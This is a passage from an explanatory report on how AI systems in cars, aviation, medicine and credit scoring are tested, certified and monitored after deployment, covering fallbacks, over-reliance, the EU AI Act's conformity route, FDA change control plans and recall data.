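The driver was supposed to be supervising throughout, so the human fallback also failed in these crashes. Late alerts may be one reason, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla about situations in which drivers may not be alerted in time to respond. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres a second. If the driver takes three seconds to react, the time Pai allows pilots in the taxiing example, the car travels 108 metres before braking and another 130 while stopping, at the braking rate used earlier.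 The warning must therefore come while the driver can still see about 240 metres ahead. A monitor that recognises fog only when visibility has dropped to 60 metres may be scored as correct in a test even though it warns the driver too late to stop.

### Whether a person corrects a wrong output

In medicine there is usually more time, but a doctor who sees the software's answer may accept it without enough thought. This is called over-reliance, and it determines how many errors reach patients:

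P(wrong result) = P(AI wrong) · P(doctor accepts it, given that the AI is wrong) + P(AI right) · P(doctor overrules it, given that the AI is right).

The FDA may ask for a comparison of doctors' performance with and without a device, but this can hide over-reliance if it reports only averages. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and doctors alone are right in 80%, whether or not the AI is right. With the AI's help, doctors are right in 95% of cases when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Their average accuracy rises to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, so the device looks like a success. But their accuracy has halved in the cases where the AI is wrong, and a patient in a group for which it often errs would be better off with an unaided doctor.

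An investigator can measure this by giving doctors a set of cases that includes known AI errors, and having other doctors of similar experience read the same cases without the AI. The errors should be ones the product really makes, because an absurd output is easier to notice than a plausible one. They should also be about as rare as in practice, since doctors who see an error in every fifth case will probably check more carefully than those who see one a month. A study with errors that rare has to be large, which makes it hard to run.

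### Stopping the car and simpler backups

Engineers can design a system to hand control to a simpler system they have verified, rather than to a person, as the hybrid collision avoidance system does with its lookup tables. This is the best answer to doubts about human takeover, but it requires a reliable signal for when to switch and a backup that can do the job. Systems that interpret images usually lack such a backup.

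For a car, the usual substitute is to stop, which is simple but not always safe. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two deadly US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it is unclear whether a monitor was involved. The crashes still show that stationary cars can be in serious danger.

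Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several of the cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo's staff were acting as a kind of monitor. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. This probably kept many cars from getting stuck, but a regional forecast cannot identify which junction will flood.

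Even a condition that is easy to write down can be hard for a car to recognise on the road, and if the car misses it, nothing triggers the backup. Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). At the end of November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

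The fallback's own failures count towards the total risk:

P(failure) = P(system answers and is wrong) + P(handover) · P(fallback fails, given a handover).

Suppose one in 1,000 handovers leads to an accident. In the weather example, a monitor that detects 96% of fog cases and wrongly rejects 1% of other cases hands over about 2% of the time, which adds 0.2 failures per 10,000 cases. If it wrongly rejects 30% of other cases, it hands over about 31% of the time and adds about 3 failures per 10,000, more than the whole target. False alarms are therefore a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. The risk from handovers also depends on where they happen, since a driver who takes over in fog is likely to do worse than on an average day.

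### Testing the monitor and the fallback together

Testers can measure much of this for a particular product. In the weather example, they could show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches enough fog if it recognised all 82 of 82 separate spells of fog. That number is manageable, but a monitor that really catches 99% of fog would have only a 44% chance of passing, so a developer would want a larger test that allows a few misses.

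Testers would also have to record how early each warning came, how often the monitor raised false alarms in ordinary use, and how many of the model's errors it caught. They should choose some of the test conditions without telling the developer, because a monitor tuned to fog may not detect frosted blur. To test the fallback, they would need to run trials with ordinary users who do not know when a handover will come, or test the backup system in the conditions that trigger it.

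Such tests can establish whether the monitor works for conditions that someone can name and reproduce. For causes of error that nobody has thought of, the best available evidence is a long record of use in which the manufacturer investigates every error, including those the monitor did not flag.

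## Who should set the required level of performance?

Every acceptance test compares a system with a required level of performance, such as 2 missed signs in 10,000. If the level is too lenient, an unsafe system can pass even a perfect test. Aviation authorities set the level according to how severe a failure would be. FDA reviewers judge it device by device. Under the EU AI Act, the maker chooses, justifies and declares the level.

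### The authority, the reviewers or the maker

Aviation can use a few fixed numbers because component failures lead to a few kinds of outcome, from extra work for the crew to the loss of the aircraft. An applicant can't negotiate these numbers. But each number applies to an aircraft function, not to a learned model, so Pai had to derive the permitted miss rate per image. Even in aviation, therefore, the applicant helps set the level the model must reach.

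Reviewers who judge each system individually can consider factors that a severity table leaves out, such as how often doctors miss the same disease. This allowed the FDA to accept IDx-DR, which misses 13% of cases. But the level reviewers set for one system may never become a general rule, and the one for IDx-DR did not.

The maker usually knows the product best and can set a level for a new use before any authority has studied that use, but it also has an interest in passing. Suppose a model gets 680 of 1,000 random cases right, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 65.5%. A maker who chooses the level after seeing this result can declare 65% and pass. The test then shows that the declaration is true, but not that 65% is good enough. A true declaration helps a hospital compare two products, but it does little for a job applicant, who has no say in which software sorts the applications.

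### The AI Act's route in steps

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI in those products is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs third-party assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text with the latest changes marked. For a provider, the Act's term for the maker, the route is as follows:

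1. **Manage the risks (Article 9).** The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose.
2. **Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15).** The Act gives no figure. The provider must state the level and the metric in the instructions for use.
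3. **Document the system (Article 11 and Annex IV).** The file must include the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.
4. **Assess conformity (Article 43).** For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own quality management and documentation. Biometric systems need an outside body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the product's own law.
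5. **Declare conformity.** The provider signs the EU declaration and affixes the CE mark.

An outside body can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But it also has to decide what "appropriate" means, and few products will reach an outside body by this route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that biometrics is currently the only Annex III area that involves outside bodies. It adds that AI in a product does not automatically require an outside assessment if the law covering that product lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead.

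Harmonised standards are supposed to make the Act's vague duties concrete. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, says they define how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. A provider who follows a standard gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard included a minimum accuracy, the committee that wrote it would in effect set the required level.

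### Which standards exist in late 2026

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, which European Commission's *General FAQ* lists. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. According to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was in place:

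| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | Framework standard | In development; a technical report has existed since 2024 |

The date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert. The entries on risk management and the technical report come from a list on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* includes the conformity assessment framework among the planned standards.

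CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the finished standard specifies how an AI provider should define, run and maintain its quality management. A provider can therefore benefit from a presumption that its quality management complies, but no standard yet offers the same presumption for its model's accuracy.

The draft on accuracy may not set a required level either. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, a national version from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia whose comment period closed in January 2026, describes its requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across sectors. Such a standard can explain how to choose a metric and report a result, but it is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for credit scoring.

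If standards are late, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" itself. In October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules for this fallback (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Who writes the standards matters because standards committees are less visible than legislatures. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

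### The new dates, medical devices and aviation

EU legislators postponed the high-risk requirements partly because these standards were missing. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without a new assessment as long as the design doesn't change. A supplier that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years.

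The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the EU's device rules. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had wanted a single procedure under the device rules, and in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) it complains that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. The Omnibus offers some relief by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the Act's corresponding duties can be reduced. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to simplify the device rules, would also amend the list of product laws in the Act's Annex I.

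There could be too few assessors for devices. Bodies that already assess products under laws such as the device rules may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for products begin, so these bodies will need to be designated under the AI Act by then.

Aviation is in a different part of Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply to it directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, and EASA's NPA 2025-07 is part of that work. Aviation therefore keeps its safety objectives, and the duty of "appropriate" accuracy will apply to aircraft through rules that already contain numbers. The Omnibus moves machinery into the same part of the annex, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by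 2 August 2028.

### Documents without a testable quality

Nessler and colleagues criticised the draft Act in 2023 for requiring a huge volume of documentation without defining any quality that an assessor could test. They think such a conformity assessment creates a false sense of trust. They make the same criticism of the standards bodies, which they accuse of treating real performance guarantees as unrealistic.

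They object that "intended purpose" is too vague to sample from, and that a test set can't be called "sufficiently representative" without random sampling, which the draft never mentioned. They also argue that a requirement for unbiased data achieves nothing without a measurable definition of non-discrimination. In their view, the required accuracy should follow from the risk analysis, but neither the draft nor the standards then in preparation required this.

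In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) expect developers to have trouble translating the EU's AI Act into technical measures, as they did with the EU's data protection law, because the Act does not come with techniques for meeting its principles.

The criticism is slightly too strong for the final Act, because Article 9 requires the provider to set thresholds before testing, which gives an assessor something to test. But the Act does not prescribe how strict the thresholds must be, how many cases the test needs or how testers should sample them. A provider could meet its own threshold on a hand-picked test set and present the result as evidence of appropriate accuracy.

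### Why one law cannot fix every number

The AI Act covers uses that have little in common. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the Fraunhofer assessment catalogue, that quality criteria depend heavily on the application. They contrast software that analyses job applications with software that inspects car bodies. An inspector can re-examine a car body to check whether the software was right, but nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

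A single number would also produce absurd results. If the law required 95% accuracy everywhere, a program that reported "no cancer" for every screening mammogram would pass, because screening finds breast cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women. IDx-DR, which the FDA approved, would fail, because it was right for only 89% of participants in the main analysis (729 of 819). A number in a statute would be slow to change. Even standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to reduce that to four.

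This is a good argument against a universal number, but Nessler and colleagues don't propose one. A law covering all sectors could require providers to derive each minimum from a risk analysis and test on random samples whether the system meets it, without setting the level itself. It could also require a confidence bound instead of a best estimate, and a published reason for each minimum. Sector authorities could add numbers where they know enough, as the FDA's draft does for pulse oximeters.

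### A certificate attempted from documents

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify an emotion recogniser that none of them had built. It is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. They used the Fraunhofer catalogue, a long questionnaire, and compared it with two others. They could not apply TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue because TÜV AUSTRIA has not published all of it. The other, from five national audit offices, repeats fewer questions than Fraunhofer's but gives the assessor less guidance.

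They first graded the system on six dimensions of risk. Four came out as medium, and they examined two of those in detail:

- **Reliability.** The system performed well enough for its purpose, but lacked complete documentation and tests of robustness. They considered it certifiable once those were in place.
- **Fairness.** Nobody had defined groups to compare or a metric for comparing them, so the system was not certifiable without major improvements.

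The team could not answer some questions because the developers were no longer on the project and the installation's makers had not disclosed which trained model they used. The team had to assume it was the standard one. It also found that the catalogue gives little guidance on how to answer its questions, and that it has assessors examine documents but never the code, so an assessor could reach a verdict without running the system.

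### A certificate after testing

The same team then rebuilt the recogniser to test and improve it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the rebuilt version of the original had an average confidence of about 27%. A model that spread its confidence evenly across the four possible emotions would have 25%. The earlier, fairly favourable verdict on reliability was based on documents that had not revealed this low confidence.

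The comparison is inexact because the rebuilt network had about 1,700 adjustable weights and the original had more than 15,000. But it supports Nessler and colleagues on the main point, which is that a short test of the model can reveal a weakness that a long questionnaire misses.

The team added training images, simulated head coverings and poor lighting, and used a larger network. It also labelled the faces by gender, race and age so that it could compare groups. The improved model scored as follows:

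| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Female faces | 69.8% |
| Male faces | 66.2% |
| Caucasian faces | nearly 70% |
| Asian faces | 67% |
| African-American faces | 62% |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% |
| Blurred images | 54.9% |

The model met the minimum for reliability, which was 60% overall. It also passed on fairness, because the team accepted the gaps between genders and races, which were at most 7.85 percentage points. The model would have failed if the 60% minimum had applied to each age group. The team could not find more images of older people, and argued that older people were not the installation's main audience. It added that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for a different use.

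The paper does not derive the 60% or the limit on acceptable gaps from a risk analysis. The team used the catalogue to measure the right things, but it still had to decide which results were good enough, and it was assessing its own work. The AI Act classes emotion recognition as biometrics. Until harmonised standards or common specifications for accuracy exist, the provider of such a high-risk system would need an outside body to assess it, and that body would have to make the same two decisions.

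### Test criteria for banks

In finance, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned a project to develop and try out criteria and methods for testing AI, according to the tender notice, TED's *Projekt 587 TP 1*. The resulting *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (BSI, 2025) combines technical tests with document checks, suggests tools for both and describes how to apply them. It has almost 100 criteria and an accompanying study, according to the consultancy d-fine's page, also titled *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. The catalogue is meant to help banks and insurers implement the AI Act but, like Fraunhofer's, it is not a harmonised standard. A testing method also does not settle which score is good enough for loan applicants.

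A compliance officer might set the required level, as in a small demonstration in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026). The officer writes the limits for a credit-scoring model into a file, and software checks the model against them. The example uses a public data set of 1,000 cases. Three limits apply to the data before training: the balance between good and bad outcomes, and the differences in outcome by gender and by age. Two apply to the trained model: its overall accuracy, and the difference between the shares of men and women it approves.

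The software can verify whether the model stays within the limits, but not whether the officer chose sensible ones. None of the five limits covers accuracy within a group, so a model could meet them all and still be wrong about young applicants much more often than about older ones.

### How to compare the three arrangements

Accident rates can't show which arrangement protects people better, because aircraft, medical devices and credit scoring differ in far more than who sets the required level. A fair comparison needs similar products under different arrangements.

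The AI Act will make part of this possible, since providers must declare their systems' accuracy. Researchers could collect the declared levels for products with the same use, such as sorting job applications. If the levels differ widely, or always lie just below each product's test score, providers are probably fitting the level to the product. If the levels are similar and follow from a documented risk analysis, there is a stronger case for letting providers set them.

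Regulators could also compare these arrangements in an experiment. An independent panel would set the minimum for a random half of the products in one category, before seeing any results, and the makers would set it for the other half. Testers would then measure all the products on fresh random samples, overall and for a short list of groups. They would judge whether each product's performance was adequate by comparing it with the error rate of the people or older systems it replaces. If 90% of products were adequate under one arrangement and 70% under the other, about 62 products in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

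The experiment would also have to count the products that never reached the market. Otherwise, a strict panel could look good simply because it rejected every system with known errors, including some that would have made fewer errors than the people they were meant to help.

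## Does a certificate stay valid after deployment?

A test can only show that a system met the required level when it was tested, on the inputs that were typical then. Regulators have traditionally approved a fixed product once and looked at it again only when the maker changed it or something went wrong. This makes some sense for a fixed model, because everyone knows which version the evidence describes. Aviation regulators are starting with fixed models, and *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on supervising medical AI after sale, reports that manufacturers generally lock medical devices that use machine learning too.

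Others think approval should depend on continued measurement. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on guiding principles for updates, calls one-time approval insufficient because learned models change as they receive new data. That argument applies only to models that are updated. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) argues that even a fixed model gradually loses accuracy as patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions shift.

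### Three causes of decay

A certificate can go out of date because the inputs change, the manufacturer updates the model, or users apply it outside its intended use.

A change in the mix of patients is enough to lower the average. Suppose the approval of an eye device required 90% accuracy overall, and a practice's patients then grow older, so that more of them have cloudy lenses:

| Patients | Accuracy | Share at approval | Share five years later |
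|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lenses | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Cloudy lenses | 75% | 10% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | | 93% | 87% |

The model has not changed and is as accurate as before for each kind of patient, but its average accuracy falls below 90% once more than a quarter of patients have cloudy lenses. If the certificate listed the accuracy for patients with and without cloudy lenses, the practice could calculate the average from its own records without a new test.

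The calculation fails if accuracy within a group also changes. A new camera may produce images unlike any in the test. Doctors may also redefine a disease, which changes the right answer for an image even though the image and the model stay the same.

An update changes which inputs the model gets wrong, so the old test results describe a product no longer in use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* therefore warns hospitals not to assume that evidence for one version applies to a modified one.

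Uses other than the intended one are harder to assess because nobody has tested the device on those inputs. For example, a doctor might rely on a retinopathy test to rule out glaucoma. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied recalls among 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. They estimate that manufacturers recalled devices with reports of incorrect use at about 3.3 times the rate of others. The 95% interval runs from just under 1 to almost 11, so the true difference could be very large or nil.

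### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its original submission and make them later without another one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued this guidance on 4 December 2024 and a further final version on 18 August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts:

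1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will occur, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every site will get the same version.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
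3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

A plan may cover retraining to improve performance, new sources of input such as another scanner, and better performance for a subgroup of the approved patients. The intended use must stay the same. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
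|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones, if their cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

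In the ventilator example, the manufacturer planned the change but didn't follow its own protocol. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the update out. Selling a device that departs from the manufacturer's plan is generally illegal.

Most AI devices are authorised without a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 28 of 168 (16.7%), in a sample from 2024 alone.

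Change plans are limited to changes the manufacturer foresees, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them. It also reports that in the EU, the cost of a new conformity assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. A rule that protects patients from untested updates can therefore keep an outdated model in use. The EU AI Act exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The Commission's proposal for new device rules would bring change plans to the EU as well.

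### An update to Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath). If that last measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

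In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the system on the same 300 patients from two US centres. Of these patients, 83 had the disease. Some of the team work for IMVARIA.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
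| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Under the plan, the company had to rule out that version 2 was 10 or more percentage points worse than version 1 in either sensitivity or specificity. Version 2 also had to exceed the original minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It met both requirements. Version 2 found only three more of the 83 cases than version 1, so the study doesn't establish that it is better.

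The test reuses 300 patients from the study that supported version 1's authorisation. If IMVARIA tests every new version on them, it may keep versions that happen to suit these patients. The scans also come from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so they can't show how well either version works with today's scanners and patients. The comparison protects patients against a bad update but not against a change in the inputs. The FDA's guidance does recommend that manufacturers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

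### When a better average hides a worse subgroup

Retraining can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 93% for 900 of 1,000 patients and lowers it from 85% to 75% for the other 100. The average rises from 89.5% to 91.2%. This can easily happen if the new training data include few patients from the smaller group, because training adjusts the whole model to fit those data.

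The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with the original as well as with the last one. Otherwise, small losses could add up from update to update, as they can along a chain of predicate devices. It also recommends that manufacturers identify high-risk subgroups to test and explain how they will detect a decline in a subgroup's performance after release. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the plan should state when the manufacturer will return to an earlier version.

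However, the guidance sets no limit on how much accuracy a subgroup may lose, and small groups are hard to check. Running both versions on the same scans helps, because only patients on whom the versions disagree affect the comparison. If two equally good versions disagree on 10% of patients with the disease, a test needs about 62 patients with the disease in a subgroup to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point loss of sensitivity. In the Fibresolve study, about 43 of the 300 patients were not White. If they had the disease at the same rate as everyone else, only about 12 of them had it.

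According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, the protocol requires a check that version 2 is not inferior in subgroups, but they describe their published subgroup results as exploratory and intended only to reveal gross inconsistencies. The results show no clear harm. However, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, so the update did not improve detection for the patients whose disease is hardest to see.

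### Why recalls come early

A recall is a public sign that an approved device has a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance.

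The study's survival figures imply that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year. The risk fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. If distribution shift caused most recalls, we would expect the risk to rise as devices aged. The decline suggests that most of the faults behind these recalls were present at clearance, and better testing might have found them. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

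Ren and colleagues found 43 recalls among their 903 devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Devices with no information about clinical studies again had a higher recall rate, 1.39 times that of the other devices, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The link between missing evidence and recalls is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

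Recalls are also a poor measure of gradual decay. *AEGIS* points out that a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. A clinic that misses a few more cases each year has no single incident to report.

Measuring performance directly in ordinary use would be more informative, but the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that many AI devices are still evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks. Fibresolve's results differed widely between data sets even though the model hadn't changed. Version 1 detected 67% of cases in its development data and 41% in the 300 patients. Among the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind the device is meant for, it detected 55%. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that the figure on the label holds for its own patients.

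### When the right answer arrives late or never

Waymo can keep comparing its cars with human drivers because a serious crash is hard to overlook. But a missed diagnosis may stay hidden for years, and a bank may never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

In screening, the answers that do arrive are a biased selection. Patients with a positive result from IDx-DR go to a specialist, who confirms or rejects it, while patients with a negative result usually go home. Suppose the device's sensitivity in the 2018 trial had been 77% instead of 87%, with the same number of false alarms. Among the 819 participants with results, the numbers would have been:

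| | At 87% sensitivity | At 77% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a positive result | 29% | 26% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 73% | 70% |
| Missed cases | 25 | 46 |

A clinic can observe the first two figures, which barely move. The missed cases nearly double, but the clinic wouldn't see them.

Manufacturers and hospitals therefore monitor indirect signs of performance. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, lists several that can be measured without knowing the right answer, including shifts in the input data, missing values and how often doctors override the system. It recommends that a monitoring plan state in advance how often to measure, who is responsible, and what result should trigger an investigation, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal of the system.

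Input changes and override rates can both be misleading signs of a model's accuracy. A change in the inputs may be harmless, as when a new camera produces brighter images that the model still classifies correctly. If doctors redefine the disease, accuracy can fall without any change in the inputs. If doctors override the model less often, the model may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking its output.

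A random audit avoids these problems by sending a random selection of patients with negative results for a full eye examination, which shows whether they have the disease. To have an 80% chance of noticing the drop in the table, the clinic would need to examine about 280 of these patients, or more in a practice where fewer patients have the disease. A manufacturer with many customers can afford this, but it is a burden for a single clinic, so somebody has to organise the audit across sites.

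### What regulators require so far

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring. Yoo and Bailey write in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that such a plan would include ways to detect a change in performance, look for its cause and deploy a correction. They think the FDA may later require these plans in submissions.

In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked which performance measures and data sources manufacturers and hospitals use, how they combine automatic checks with expert review, and what triggers a closer investigation. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinics, and said the request did not propose any change in policy. The American Medical Informatics Association's reply, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the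 Real World*, is dated 1 December 2025, the deadline for comments.

By autumn 2026 the FDA had not introduced a general monitoring requirement, although the August discussion paper on generative AI again raised evaluation after sale. The agency can already require monitoring for individual kinds of device. It said in a presentation that special controls for generative AI devices could include a performance monitoring plan.

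EASA's proposal of November 2025 goes further and would make in-service monitoring a general duty. Monitoring is easier in aviation because the right answer is often available afterwards. For example, engineers could check the system that detects no-entry signs by comparing its recorded detections with the aircraft's position and a map of the airport's signs.

Failures in aviation are rare, which makes an increase in their rate hard to detect. If the sign detector misses 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations, engineers should expect about 10 misses in 50,000 operations. If they investigate when they count 16 or more, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled. A fleet with 500 taxi operations a day would need 100 days to complete 50,000. For a failure limited to one in a billion flight hours, no fleet could collect enough evidence, so engineers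 would have to monitor more frequent indicators, such as misses in single images.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests making clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The recall figures support an early deadline, perhaps after a year, because recalls are most likely early on. But with only a single renewal, a regulator would miss a change in patients five years later. To catch it, the regulator would have to make approval depend on repeated audits and decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy would suspend it.
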